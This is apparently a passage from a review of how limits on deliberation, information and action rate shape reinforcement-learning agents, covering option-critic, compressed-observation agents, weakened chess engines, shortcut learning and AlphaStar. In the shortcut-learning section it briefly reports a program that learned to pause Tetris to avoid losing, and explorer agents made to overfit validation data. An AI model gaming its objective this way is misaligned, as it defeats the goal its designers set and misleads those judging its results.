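An agent that chooses again can always pick the option it is already following, so choosing again is worth at least as much as continuing if the agent uses the same estimates for both. Liu and Jing (2026) prove in *When Do Options Help?* that a rule that ends an option unless continuing is strictly better will then end it at every step. Reward alone therefore gives such an agent no reason to stick to a course of action, and lasting options have to come from something else, such as a deliberation cost.

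Liu and Jing's experiments also suggest caution about treating high scores as evidence of hierarchy. They trained agents to reach a goal in a small grid of four rooms, using option-critic, the method that Harb and colleagues built on. Agents with one, two, four and eight options needed about 963, 821, 377 and 117 steps on average. When Liu and Jing forced agents to choose an option again after every step, so that no option could last, the results were nearly the same, at 963, 822, 384 and 123 steps.

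The extra options were useful as backups. Within a single option, the agent often settled on the first action that looked good in a given place and never tried another. With eight options, at least one usually had a workable action there. Once Liu and Jing added random exploration during training, an agent with one option needed only about 37 steps. The experiments show that an agent can improve as it gets more options without using any of them as a multi-step course of action. They don't explain the Atari scores, because they had no deliberation cost.

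Options can also collapse in the opposite way, with the agent following a single option throughout. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, notes that this sometimes happens to agents trained with option-critic, and that it is no more hierarchical than choosing every action separately. A deliberation cost is meant to prevent such failures, but the right cost depends on the size of the rewards in each environment. The overview lists a more general remedy as an open problem.

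Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, propose a self-adjusting penalty for ending an option. It equals the estimated value of the current option minus that of the best alternative, or zero if the alternative is at least as good. If the current option is worth 8 and the best alternative 5, the penalty is 3. If the alternative rises to 9, the penalty is zero. An agent that learned this penalty by maximizing its own reward would set it to zero, so a separate part of the training program fits it to the difference in value.

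Ammoura and colleagues tested this in Pinball, a simulation in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles to a target. When they moved the target partway through training, agents with the new cost succeeded in 52% of the first ten attempts, compared with 18% for agents with a fixed cost. This flexibility is useful, but it weakens the case for predictability. An observer can rely on an agent with a fixed cost to stay on course even when something slightly better turns up, but the new cost falls to zero in exactly those cases.

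### A penalty for each bit of observation

A deliberation cost doesn't restrict how closely an agent reacts to its surroundings while it follows an option. *Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) penalizes the agent's use of information instead. Its agent consists of three neural networks. An encoder turns each observation into a code of up to 50 numbers, a policy picks an action from the code, and a model predicts the next code using only the current code and action.

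The agent pays only for information that its model failed to predict. If z is the current code, a the action, s′ the next observation and z′ the next code, the penalty is

λ × [log φ(z′|s′) − log m(z′|z, a)]

Here φ is the encoder, m is the model and λ is the penalty per bit. Suppose the next code means that the car ahead is braking. From an observation of the road, the encoder assigns this code a probability of 0.9. If the model had assigned it 0.45 in advance, the agent is penalized for log₂(0.9/0.45), or one bit. If the model had also assigned it 0.9, there is no penalty. Eysenbach and colleagues describe this as a "refund" for bits that the agent predicted.

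An agent can reduce this penalty by ignoring details, but it can also seek out predictable situations. Suppose overtaking a car earns 10 points and uses 20 bits, because the agent has to track the oncoming traffic, while following the car earns 9 points and uses 5 bits. If the penalty is λ points per bit, overtaking is worth 10 − 20λ and following is worth 9 − 5λ, so following is better once λ exceeds 1/15. If the agent learns to predict the car ahead and needs only 2 bits to follow it, the threshold falls to 1/18. A high enough penalty would stop the agent from driving at all. If parking earns nothing and uses no bits, it is better than following at 5 bits once λ exceeds 1.8.

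In practice the designer caps the average number of bits, and the training program adjusts the penalty per bit, λ, raising it when the agent exceeds the cap and lowering it when the agent is below. A designer who thinks in bits per observation may find this easier than guessing how much reward to subtract for each bit.

Eysenbach and colleagues found similar behavior in a driving simulator that rewarded speed and penalized crashes. When agents could overtake by using the oncoming lane, those allowed fewer bits of information passed fewer cars. In a second task, where overtaking was impossible, an agent capped at 0.1 bits left a longer gap to the car in front. Agents used more bits when another car was within 15 meters, and staying over 30 meters behind avoided this. Similarly, a walking robot needed the most information whenever a foot touched the ground, and under a tight cap it took fewer,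 longer strides.

The refund makes a tight cap on information much less damaging. On a simulated walking task with a cap of 0.3 bits per observation, the method scored 3,562 points. Two standard methods that compress each observation separately scored about 530, and a similar method with memory added scored 1,978. On a running task, the agent capped at 0.3 bits used only two of the 50 numbers in its code, while an uncapped agent used all 50.

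The learned codes also resemble options in that one code can guide many steps of behavior and be reused on a new task. After training an agent to push an object, Eysenbach and colleagues gave it a new task and used a search program to choose one or two codes at the start. Each code drove the agent for 75 to 100 steps, with the model supplying the later codes. The agent learned new tasks faster this way than from scratch, although learning from scratch eventually did better on the hardest task. A penalty on information can therefore produce reusable chunks of behavior without an explicit penalty on decisions.

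### Acting with missing or corrupted observations

If an agent relies on little information, it should cope better when some of that information is missing or wrong. To test this, Eysenbach and colleagues removed observations at random and let their agents fill the gaps with the model's predictions. The agents did about as well as the alternatives when no observations were missing, and better when many were. In another test, the researchers disturbed a four-legged robot's position in the most harmful way they could find. Agents using three or more bits flipped over, while those using fewer stayed upright. Compressed agents also did better when the researchers made the robot heavier or the ground more slippery.

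The extreme case is open-loop control, in which the agent acts without any new observations, like someone who crosses a familiar room in the dark. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that switching to open-loop control loses at most

R_max × √(C/2)

where R_max is the largest possible total reward and C is the total information the agent uses, with later steps discounted. With γ = 0.99, an average of 0.005 per step gives C ≈ 0.5, so the agent loses at most half of the largest possible reward. But the guarantee becomes empty above an average of 0.02 per step, and the experiments used caps of 0.1 or more. At 0.1, the formula allows a loss of around twice the largest possible reward, which rules out nothing. The case that these agents can act blind therefore rests on the experiments.

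Robustness also differs from predictability to an observer. An agent that keeps walking when its sensors fail may be behaving regularly, but the test measures its reward, not whether an observer could have predicted its steps.

### Simple sequences of actions

*Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (Saanum, Éltető and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to measuring what a bystander sees, because it penalizes action sequences that are hard to predict or compress from the actions alone. It tests two measures of simplicity. The first is LZ4, a file-compression program that replaces repeated data with a pointer to an earlier copy. The penalty grows with the length that each new action adds to the compressed file, so repeating left-right-left-right incurs little penalty. The second is a neural network that learns during training to predict the agent's next action from its previous ones.

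If an agent never acts at random, the mutual information between situations and actions equals the uncertainty about its action, so an agent that uses less information is more predictable. Suppose such an agent has two possible actions and uses half a bit per decision. It must choose its usual action about 89% of the time, so a forecaster who can't see the situation will be right 89% of the time by always guessing that action. An agent that uses a full bit chooses each action half the time, and the same forecaster can be right only half the time.

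Saanum and colleagues compared their agents with SAC, a standard algorithm, on eight simulated robot tasks. The LZ4 agent learned at least as quickly as SAC on all eight and often ended with more reward. Simplicity seems to have helped it search, probably because good running and walking are repetitive. The agent with the learned predictor earned only about 75% as much reward as the LZ4 agent on the hopping, running and walking tasks, but the most reward per bit on five of the eight tasks.

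The agent's movements were simple but odd. It held some joints still for the whole episode and switched others back and forth between two extremes. One walker pushed itself along mostly with its left leg. A sequence model can easily predict this gait, and perhaps a person could too after watching a few strides, but people don't normally walk that way.

Which behavior counts as simple also depends on the measure. In a small maze, the shortest route alternated between up and right. Agents with a penalty on sequences took this staircase route because the pattern repeats. An agent with a penalty on each action separately preferred going all the way up and then all the way right. SAC varied among several routes. Both simple routes would be easy to describe, but someone with the other kind of simplicity in mind would predict the wrong one.

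The results on noise and open-loop control are mixed. The LZ4 agent earned the most reward at every level of observation noise, but its reward fell to 28% of its noise-free level, compared with 30% for SAC, so its lead doesn't come from losing proportionally less. In the open-loop test, the agents acted normally for 15 steps, then the simplicity measure alone generated the remaining actions. LZ4 did nearly as well as the learned predictor on the running and walking tasks, which shows that good movement in those tasks is repetitive. On a swimming task, random actions beat the learned predictor until Saanum and colleagues gave it 25 starting steps.

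### Paying to take control

An agent can also have a default and pay only to depart from it. Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, add a "lazy" action that hands the current step to a default policy. Every other action incurs a penalty, η. The best policy takes control only when

(value of the best action) − (average value under the default policy) > η

Suppose an agent playing Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, picks one of three moves at random by default. While the ball is far away, all three moves are worth 10 points, so the gap between the best move and the random average is zero. When the ball is about to arrive, the move that saves it is still worth 10, but the other two are worth 7. The random average is then 8, so the gap is 2, and the agent takes control if the penalty for doing so is less than 2.

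Jacq and colleagues found this pattern in trained agents. In Breakout, the agent took control shortly before the ball reached the paddle. In Bowling, it took control while aiming, then let the random default choose its moves once the ball was rolling and they no longer had any effect. Controlling few steps didn't always hurt the score. In Gravitar, an agent that controlled fewer than 10% of its steps scored almost as much as DQN, a standard agent that controls all of them. In Zaxxon, an agent that controlled fewer than 30% of its steps scored 80% as much as DQN.

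*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the method as a way to see where taking over is critical. That seems right, and it could help someone decide which moments of a long recording to watch. But if the default is random, the method makes the agent's individual actions very hard to predict. If an agent has three possible moves and takes control on a tenth of its steps, it moves at random on the rest. Even a forecaster who knew every controlled move in advance could be right only 40% of the time (0.1 + 0.9/3).

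A sensible default avoids this problem. In one of Jacq and colleagues' tests, the agent has to cross three rivers by slippery bridges. The default policy is optimal on land but moves at random on the bridges, and the agent takes control only on the bridges. An observer who knows the default can predict everything the agent does on land. The choice of default therefore probably matters more for predictability than the penalty does.

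The penalty still needs careful tuning. In another test, the agent could collect a small reward from an apple nearby, or find a key, open a door and reach a treasure worth much more. With no penalty, agents usually settled for the apple. With η = 0.03, they explored longer and learned to reach the treasure. With η = 0.05, they never took control.

*Timing is Everything* (2022) describes agents that are either penalized for each action or limited to a fixed number of actions. Separate components learn when to act and what to do. The agent in *TempoRL* (2021) picks an action together with the number of steps to repeat it. Walking beside a simulated cliff, it reached the goal with four decisions, one of which it needed only because it could skip at most seven steps at a time.

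### Predictable to a model or to a person

In Eysenbach and colleagues' title, "predictable" means predictable to the agent's own model, which receives the agent's internal code and each action it takes. A pedestrian trying to predict a car driven by such an agent can see only the car. Training also adjusts the agent and the model to each other over millions of steps, and the pedestrian has no part in that process.

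This mutual adjustment can make behavior easy for the model to forecast without making it easy for a person. Saanum and colleagues note that their agent benefits from signaling its next moves to its sequence model. For example, a robot might slightly twitch one joint before it turns. The model could learn this signal, but a person might not notice it. People might also learn the signal if the twitch were large and consistent, but the penalty doesn't favor signals that people can see.

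A stronger model makes the problem worse. If an agent chooses its moves with a fixed formula whose output looks random, a model that has learned the formula can forecast every move. The agent then incurs almost no penalty, while a person sees only noise. Saanum and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated sequence model could learn to predict complex behavior, and suggest also penalizing the model's complexity. A fixed program such as LZ4 can't learn an agent's signals, which makes it a safer measure of simplicity in this respect. But it detects only exact repetition, so it would rate "walk to the nearest exit" as complicated if each exit required different steps, although a person could easily forecast that behavior.

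Penalizing computation also does not make a strategy readable. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies*, from 2020, deals with policies that decide which planning steps are worth the computation, the kind of trade-off that resource-rational models use to explain how people break up tasks. It describes the policies that most methods produce as "very difficult to interpret". It therefore adds a training stage that imitates the finished policy in a form people can read, which would be unnecessary if the penalty alone made the policies easy to understand.

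Harb, Eysenbach, Saanum, Jacq and their colleagues don't report testing whether people could forecast an agent's actions. The evidence that people would understand these agents comes mostly from the researchers' own interpretations of pictures. Jacq and colleagues write that the timing of their agent's decisions matches their intuitions, and *TempoRL* bases its claim of interpretability on plots of where the agent decides. Researchers who know both the game and the method can find a sensible pattern more easily than other people. Schuff and colleagues' experiment with sentiment labels is a reason not to rely on such impressions, because explanations changed how predictable a program felt without improving people's forecasts.

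A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could stop a driving video at random moments, ask people whether the car will overtake in the next five seconds, and compare their accuracy for agents with different caps. People would probably do better with the compressed agents, since someone who always answers "no" will nearly always be right about a car that almost never overtakes. They might do no better at forecasting its exact speed or steering, because the penalty doesn't require those to follow a pattern that people know. The test would also have to compare agents that earn similar rewards, since an agent can be easy to forecast simply because it attempts very little. Eysenbach and colleagues list lower reward as the main limitation of their method.

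## The case that limits make agents weaker or stranger, not more human

The chess site Lichess lets people play against eight weakened versions of an engine, each with a different cap on how far it searches ahead. Many chess players feel that these versions don't make the same moves and mistakes as people at their level, which they should if the caps made them humanlike.

Sceptics argue from chess that a system doesn't become more like a person as it gets weaker. They also argue, from research on image recognition, that a tight limit favors whatever strategy uses the fewest resources, even though that strategy may stop working when conditions change.

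### Weakened chess engines

To test whether weakening a chess engine makes it more humanlike, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg measured how often its moves matched those of human players in nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900 (the average rating on Lichess is 1525). They skipped the first five moves by each side, which players often know by heart.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested three families of engines. Stockfish searches possible continuations and, at the time, scored positions with rules that human experts had written. The researchers capped its search at depths from 1 to 15. Leela is an open-source version of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They used eight snapshots of Leela from different stages of training. Maia uses the same kind of neural network as Leela, but each version learned from 12 million human games in a single rating band.

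| Engine | Band it predicted best | Accuracy in that band |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, early snapshot | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela, middle snapshot | 1100 | 37.1% |
| Leela, late snapshot | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia, trained on 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia, trained on 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

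Limiting Stockfish to a shallow search didn't make it play like a weak human. Every version was most accurate on the strongest players, and the deepest search gave the best predictions for players at almost every level. The strongest version is therefore the best one for guessing an amateur's next move, even though it would easily beat the amateur. Accuracy didn't rise steadily with depth, however, since depth 5 did worse than depth 1.

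Capping Stockfish's search depth changed more than half of its moves but hardly made it play more like a weak human. It chose the same move as the Maia model trained on 1100-rated players in 42% of positions at depth 15 and 43% at depth 1. The two versions of Stockfish agreed with each other in only 45% of positions.

Stockfish also has a setting for playing at a target rating. According to *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026), it evaluates several moves at shallow depth, then applies a random bias that can favor a weaker one. Human errors are less random. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a network to forecast blunders, defined as moves that cut the player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. On a test set where guessing would be right half the time, the network was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone, and 71.7% when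 it also had details such as the players' ratings and remaining time. People find some positions much harder than others, and an engine with random errors won't reliably make mistakes in the same positions.

Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025), in *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, compared the playing styles of humans and engines instead of their individual moves. They treat a position as a network that links each piece to the pieces it attacks or defends and to the empty squares it contests. Tension is high when this network is dense, and a game's total tension is the sum over its first 150 half-moves. Total tension rises with rating in human games and with search depth in Stockfish's, so a shallower search brings Stockfish closer to humans on this measure. But at depths 1 to 5, its games still had more tension than human games at the same estimated rating. The highest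 tension reached during a game rises with rating among people but falls slightly as Stockfish searches deeper.

Cerioli and colleagues acknowledge that they matched depths to human ratings very roughly. They also usually start Stockfish's games from openings played by top humans, which could add tension that an ordinary player's games wouldn't have. Their result is consistent with the move-matching evidence but weaker than it.

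### Limits imposed after training

A defender of resource rationality can fairly reply that the Stockfish result probably doesn't test bounded optimality, which makes predictions about the best program for a given limit. Stockfish's developers built it to win with a deep search, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg capped the search afterwards. Nobody looked for the best program that searches only one move ahead, and the capped Stockfish is unlikely to be it. The best program might, for example, give less credit for winning a pawn, because it can't check whether the opponent will recapture.

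The Leela result partly answers this. Leela learned to evaluate positions from its own games, so handwritten rules or a sudden cut in search depth can't explain its poor match with weak players. Its weaker snapshots did predict the lowest-rated players better than they predicted stronger ones, which is a faint sign that weaker snapshots play more like weaker people. But the early snapshot in the table matched only 26.3% of the lowest-rated players' moves. The late snapshot predicted all the rating bands about equally well, and it predicted weak players better than the weak snapshots did.

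Stopping training early is still different from training under a limit. An early snapshot of Leela comes from partway through training meant to produce a very strong player. Someone with only one evening to learn chess would learn a few rules of thumb that help immediately, rather than take the first evening of a ten-year course for grandmasters. An agent that had to do its best with very few games, or with a very small network, might also learn something quite different from an early Leela.

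Self-play also seems to follow a different path from human learning. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that AlphaZero began by giving every opening move equal weight, even bad ones, and then narrowed its choices. In recorded human chess, players began with a narrow range of openings and later broadened it. The human record covers centuries of chess rather than one beginner's progress, but the difference still gives reason to doubt that a version of the program saved early in training resembles a human novice.

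A fairer test would train agents by self-play from the start with different caps on search or memory, then measure how often they match human moves. None of the engines in McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's comparison was trained this way. The comparison is strong evidence against weakening a finished engine to make it humanlike, but it does not show whether training under a limit would work.

Maia is one case where less computation did help. It normally picks the move its network gives the highest probability, without any search. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small tree search, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, probably because search favors winning moves over the ones people play. Leaving out search made Maia more humanlike, but Maia had already learned from human games. Stockfish had not, and its accuracy fell when it searched less. Human-trained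 models have kept their lead over both conventional engines, typically by 5 to 15 points according to *Maia-2* (2024).

### Why the cheapest strategy may be a shortcut

When an agent is trained under a limit, the strategy that best fits the limit may be a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases in which networks do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. A network that seems to recognize cows may rely on grass, and fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Another network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

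Agents find shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that learned to pause Tetris to avoid losing. Limits on action or observation could make this trick more attractive, since pausing takes one action and very little information about the board. For example, a cap on actions per minute would make real play harder without affecting pausing.

People also take shortcuts, as when a student memorizes a chapter for a multiple-choice exam. But a rule that is easy for a network may not be easy for a person. Networks often recognize objects by texture, so they may label a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Which rules are easy also depends on the type of network. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell stars from moons, and it learned where each shape usually appeared in the image instead of what it looked like. They note that a convolutional network,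 which applies the same filters across the whole image, couldn't have taken this shortcut. Two learners under equally tight limits may therefore take different shortcuts, and there is little reason to expect a network to take the one a person would.

Neural networks tend to learn simple rules even when nobody imposes a limit, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed how strong it can be. Networks were trained to sort images into two classes, one with a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car and the other with a one above a photograph of a truck. Several standard networks classified the images perfectly but relied only on the digit. Swapping the photographs at random didn't change their answers, even though a network trained on the photographs alone was about 95% accurate.

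The bias can also reduce accuracy under the original conditions. In another of Shah and colleagues' datasets, a simple feature gave the right answer 95% of the time, while each of several complicated features always gave it. The networks relied only on the simple feature and were about 95% accurate. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, networks of the same size learned the complicated ones and reached 100%. The networks had enough capacity to learn the complicated features, so an agent without an imposed limit can also take shortcuts.

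A limit can push an agent toward a rule that fails when conditions change, as a toy example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agent can learn one of two rules. The sound rule uses 6 bits of information per decision and scores 0.95 both in training and after conditions change. The other rule relies on a misleading cue, uses 1 bit, and scores 0.90 in training but only 0.20 after the change. An agent that maximizes its training score without a limit learns the sound rule. Under a cap of 3 bits, it can learn only the misleading one. During training, the designer sees a score just 0.05 lower, which looks like a small sacrifice for a much simpler agent, and doesn't see the drop to 0.20 until conditions change.

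A penalty can have the same effect. If each bit lowers the score by λ, the sound rule scores 0.95 − 6λ and the cue scores 0.90 − λ, so the agent prefers the cue once λ exceeds 0.01.

Penalties that don't count bits can also lead a model to rely on a misleading cue. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. A common way to keep such a model simple is to penalize the sum of its squared weights. Suppose the number to predict equals one feature, and a second feature has a correlation of 0.8 with the first but no influence on the answer. With unlimited data and no penalty, the weights are 1 and 0. If both features have a variance of 1, a penalty of 0.1 changes the weights to about 0.81 and 0.14, and a penalty of 0.5 changes them to about 0.53 and 0.25. The second feature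 gains weight because two moderate weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight.

Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty with the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in a range where raising the penalty increases reliance on the misleading feature. The test data contain the same correlation as the training data, so relying on it improves the score. A designer who tunes the penalty on such data will therefore accept some of this reliance without noticing.

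### When a limit helps

Compression can protect against a different problem, overfitting, in which a system learns accidental features of the examples it was trained or tested on. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested this on AI agents that do machine-learning research. An "explorer" agent builds one model after another and checks each on a validation set, which is made up of examples kept out of training. After many checks, it could end up with a model that does well on those examples mostly by luck.

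Bertran and colleagues restricted the flow of information from the validation set in two ways. In one experiment, the exploring agent learned only whether each new model beat its best so far, which is one bit per attempt. In the other, it saw full scores, but a fresh agent had to reproduce its result from a description of at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). Across eight datasets, one-bit feedback worked at least as well as full scores, and 32 tokens were usually enough to reproduce most of the performance.

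They also deliberately made some explorers overfit by giving them access to the validation data and telling them to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data. These false gains disappeared when a new agent worked from only the short description.

This works because the number of bits limits how many different models the explorer can reach. For given training data, ten yes-or-no answers can lead to at most 1,024. If the validation set is large, none of those models is likely to do much better on it than on new examples by luck.

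But this reasoning covers only new examples from the same source. "Grass means cow" is a very short rule, so it would easily survive compression. It works just as well on new photographs of cows in fields, but it would still fail on photographs of cows on a beach. The results therefore show that a limit can protect against lucky fits, but not that it protects against a cue that is reliable in training and unreliable elsewhere.

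A limit can remove an unreliable cue if the cue is complicated. Suppose the agent in the toy example could also memorize details of its training environment. This strategy uses 20 bits and scores 0.98 in training, but 0.20 after conditions change.

| Cap | What the agent learns | Training score | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 bits | The misleading cue | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 6 to 19 bits | The sound rule | 0.95 | 0.95 |
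| 20 bits or more | The memorized details | 0.98 | 0.20 |

A moderate cap is now best, but the training score gives no hint of this, since it keeps rising as the cap loosens.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, found a similar pattern in real networks, with the amount of training data playing the role of the cap. In their theory, a learner chooses the rule that minimizes

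L + N × D

L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits needed per example because the rule predicts imperfectly. The learner switches from a simple rule to a more accurate, complicated one when

N = (L_complicated − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complicated)

If the complicated rule takes 500 more bits to describe but saves 0.05 bits per example, the simple rule gives the lower total until there are 10,000 examples, even though its predictions are worse.

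Marty and colleagues tested this on networks that judged whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape was a reliable cue, its color was a simple but unreliable one, and a pattern of pixels along the edge of the image was complicated and unreliable. Networks choosing between shape and color relied on color until they had enough data to learn shape, while those choosing between shape and the edge pattern relied on shape until they had enough data to memorize the patterns. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed amounts of data at which networks switched cues had a correlation of 0.976. This strongly supports the theory, at least for image classifiers whose features are easy to separate.

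Whether a limit helps depends mostly on whether the sound rule is simpler than the misleading ones, and on how much more reward it brings in training. Eysenbach and colleagues' compressed robots, for example, coped better with extra weight and slippery ground, probably because the details they ignored weren't essential for walking. In the case of cows and grass, the misleading rule is simpler, so a tighter limit would make the problem worse.

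Even a limit that removes the right details can harm performance more than it helps. *Generalization Capability for Imitation Learning* (2025), a paper on robots that learn from demonstrations, points out that a policy's expected error is its training error plus the gap between its error in training and in new situations. Compression narrows this gap but often raises the training error, so the total error may not fall.

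Loosening a limit doesn't reliably remove shortcuts either. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) examines models that score answers to questions about images. It attributes their tendency to judge the text alone partly to limited capacity for representing the image, but warns that dividing images into more pieces won't solve the problem in general. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) compares a large pretrained network with a simple word-based model on a collection of true and fake news. The large network relied more on the publisher's style, and lost 2.5 times as much precision when style no longer indicated the answer. No publisher in the collection had both true and fake articles, so training couldn't distinguish checking the facts from recognizing the publisher, whatever the model's limits.

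Limiting observation is more dependable when the designer knows what to remove. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that balance a pole on a moving cart. Four features gave the position and motion of the cart and pole. Eight others were clues to the right action during training, then became random noise. A standard agent that received all 12 learned to rely partly on the clues, while restricting an agent to the first four features worked very well. A general cap on bits of information might instead have increased reliance on the clues, because a clue about whether to push left or right needs only one bit, while working out the answer from the pole's motion may take several.

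## Do limits on speed and action rate change strategy or only its surface?

A StarCraft player limited to four orders a second might change strategy and build a few strong units, which need little attention, instead of many weak ones. Or the player might build the same army as before and control it more clumsily, which changes only the surface of play, such as how often they click or how long they hold down a key.

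Unlike the capped chess engines, several agents for real-time games learned under limits on speed, reaction time or perception, so they are a better test of whether such limits change strategy or only its surface.

### AlphaStar before and after its cap

DeepMind first showed AlphaStar in a less restricted form. In December 2018 it beat two professional players, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind reported that it averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for Komincz and 678 for Wünsch, and that it took 350 milliseconds on average to act on what it observed. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking.

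Critics objected that an average action rate hides short bursts in which the agent gave many precise orders during a battle. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind wrote in an added note that Wünsch's figure was high because he used rapid-fire hotkeys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. This version of AlphaStar could also see the details of every visible unit without moving a camera.

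The later version had the camera and the cap of 22 actions in five seconds. With each action, it also chose how long to wait before looking at the game again. The wait averaged 370 milliseconds but could last several seconds, so the agent sometimes reacted late to a surprise. When it played as the Protoss, one of the game's three sides, it averaged 187 effective actions per minute and never exceeded 587. Human players averaged 165, with a maximum of 1,814. The cap still allowed short bursts, since the agent could use all 22 actions in one second and then wait for four.

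Professional players' impressions don't suggest that tighter limits made AlphaStar's style more human. Komincz, who faced the less restricted version, described "a very human style of gameplay", while another professional thought the more restricted version had its own style. These impressions are weak evidence either way, since the two players were describing different games.

In a statement that Vinyals and colleagues published with their results, Wünsch said that the capped agent, which used a camera, didn't always notice everything when he did several things at once. He found this "more human-like". Wünsch is a co-author of the paper, but his observation is plausible, because an agent that sees only part of the map has to miss something. An opponent could plan to exploit this weakness.

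### Tightening and loosening the cap

Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents under different caps, in a simplified setup with one map and only Protoss players. They measured strength as an Elo rating calculated from 11,000 games per agent. A larger gap in Elo means the stronger player wins more often.

| Cap, relative to the standard one | Actions allowed in five seconds | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
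| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | about 2 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 5 or 6 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 |
| No cap | unlimited | 1,392 |

Halving the cap on AlphaStar's action rate barely weakened it. Even at a tenth of the standard rate, it was far stronger than the game's built-in "Elite" bot, which was rated 603. Most of AlphaStar's strength in this setup therefore came from something other than speed.

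Surprisingly, the faster agents were weaker. By Vinyals and colleagues' formula, the 148-point gap means that the agent with the standard cap would win roughly 60% of its games against the one with no cap. They suggest that the faster agents may have spent their training refining small-scale control of units instead of learning diverse strategies. If so, the cap changed strategy, but this is a conjecture because the experiment measured how often the agents won, not what they built or when they attacked.

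Against the same opponents, the best strategy without a cap is at least as good as the best strategy with one, since the agent could always choose to click less. The faster agents' lower ratings must therefore come from how they trained. Every agent had the same number of training steps, and the faster ones may have needed more. They also trained against copies of themselves, which clicked as fast as they did, whereas the opponents in the test probably came from training under the standard cap. Comparing the agents' armies and the timing of their attacks would test more directly whether their strategies differed.

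The camera also reduced strength. An agent trained only to imitate people beat the Elite bot in 87% of games with the camera and 96% without it. This result doesn't show whether the two versions played differently.

Even the December 2018 agent, which had no camera, seemed to divide its attention as people do. DeepMind found that it switched between parts of the map about 30 times a minute, similar to Komincz and Wünsch, although it didn't need to. It probably learned this from recorded human games, which DeepMind also gives as one reason for its low click rate. Vinyals and colleagues found that the standard cap made no difference to the strength of an agent that only imitated people, so such an agent apparently clicks at a human pace without being forced to.

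Removing the human recordings had a much larger effect than changing the cap. In the same simplified setup, an agent with no human data rated 149, below even the game's "Very Easy" bot at 418, so the cap alone didn't produce competent play, let alone a human strategy. Imitation alone gave 936, and reinforcement learning that started from imitation gave 1,020. Penalizing departures from the imitated policy raised this to 1,400, and rewarding the agent for following strategies from human games, such as the order in which a player put up buildings, brought it to 1,540.

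### Slower reactions in Capture the Flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag without any human recordings (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). In this mode of the shooting game *Quake III Arena*, two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and "tagging" an opponent sends them back to their starting point. The agents saw only the screen and the game's points, and they played with and against one another on maps that changed from game to game.

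The fully trained agents won more often than strong human players. They landed 80% of their tags, compared with 48% for people. After an opponent came into view, the agents took an average of 258 milliseconds to attempt a tag, while people took 559.

To find out how much these advantages mattered, Jaderberg and colleagues impaired the trained agents' firing without retraining them. With their accuracy reduced to human level, the agents won less often but still more often than people. When the agents' tagging was slowed instead, their win rate against a team of scripted bots didn't change until the average time to a successful tag exceeded 375 milliseconds. At 448 milliseconds, still faster than the 627 milliseconds people took, the win rate fell to 85%. The agents could still move and notice things as quickly as before.

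Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play *Capture the Flag* while seeing everything 267 milliseconds late, a delay similar to the reaction times of video game players. Strong human players won only 21% of games against them. The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as people did, but they picked up, captured and recovered flags more often. Their success therefore doesn't seem to depend on superhuman reactions. The comparison of tags and flag events doesn't include agents without the delay, so it can't show whether the delay changed the agents' tactics.

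The original agents, which had no added delay, already used some humanlike tactics. They defended their own base, followed teammates and waited in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Jaderberg and colleagues cut games into two-second pieces, had a program sort these into 32 kinds of behavior, and counted how often each kind occurred in play by agents and by people. The agents overtook strong human players at around 180,000 training games, and their play was closest to people's at 200,000. They then became less humanlike as they improved, with training continuing to 450,000 games.

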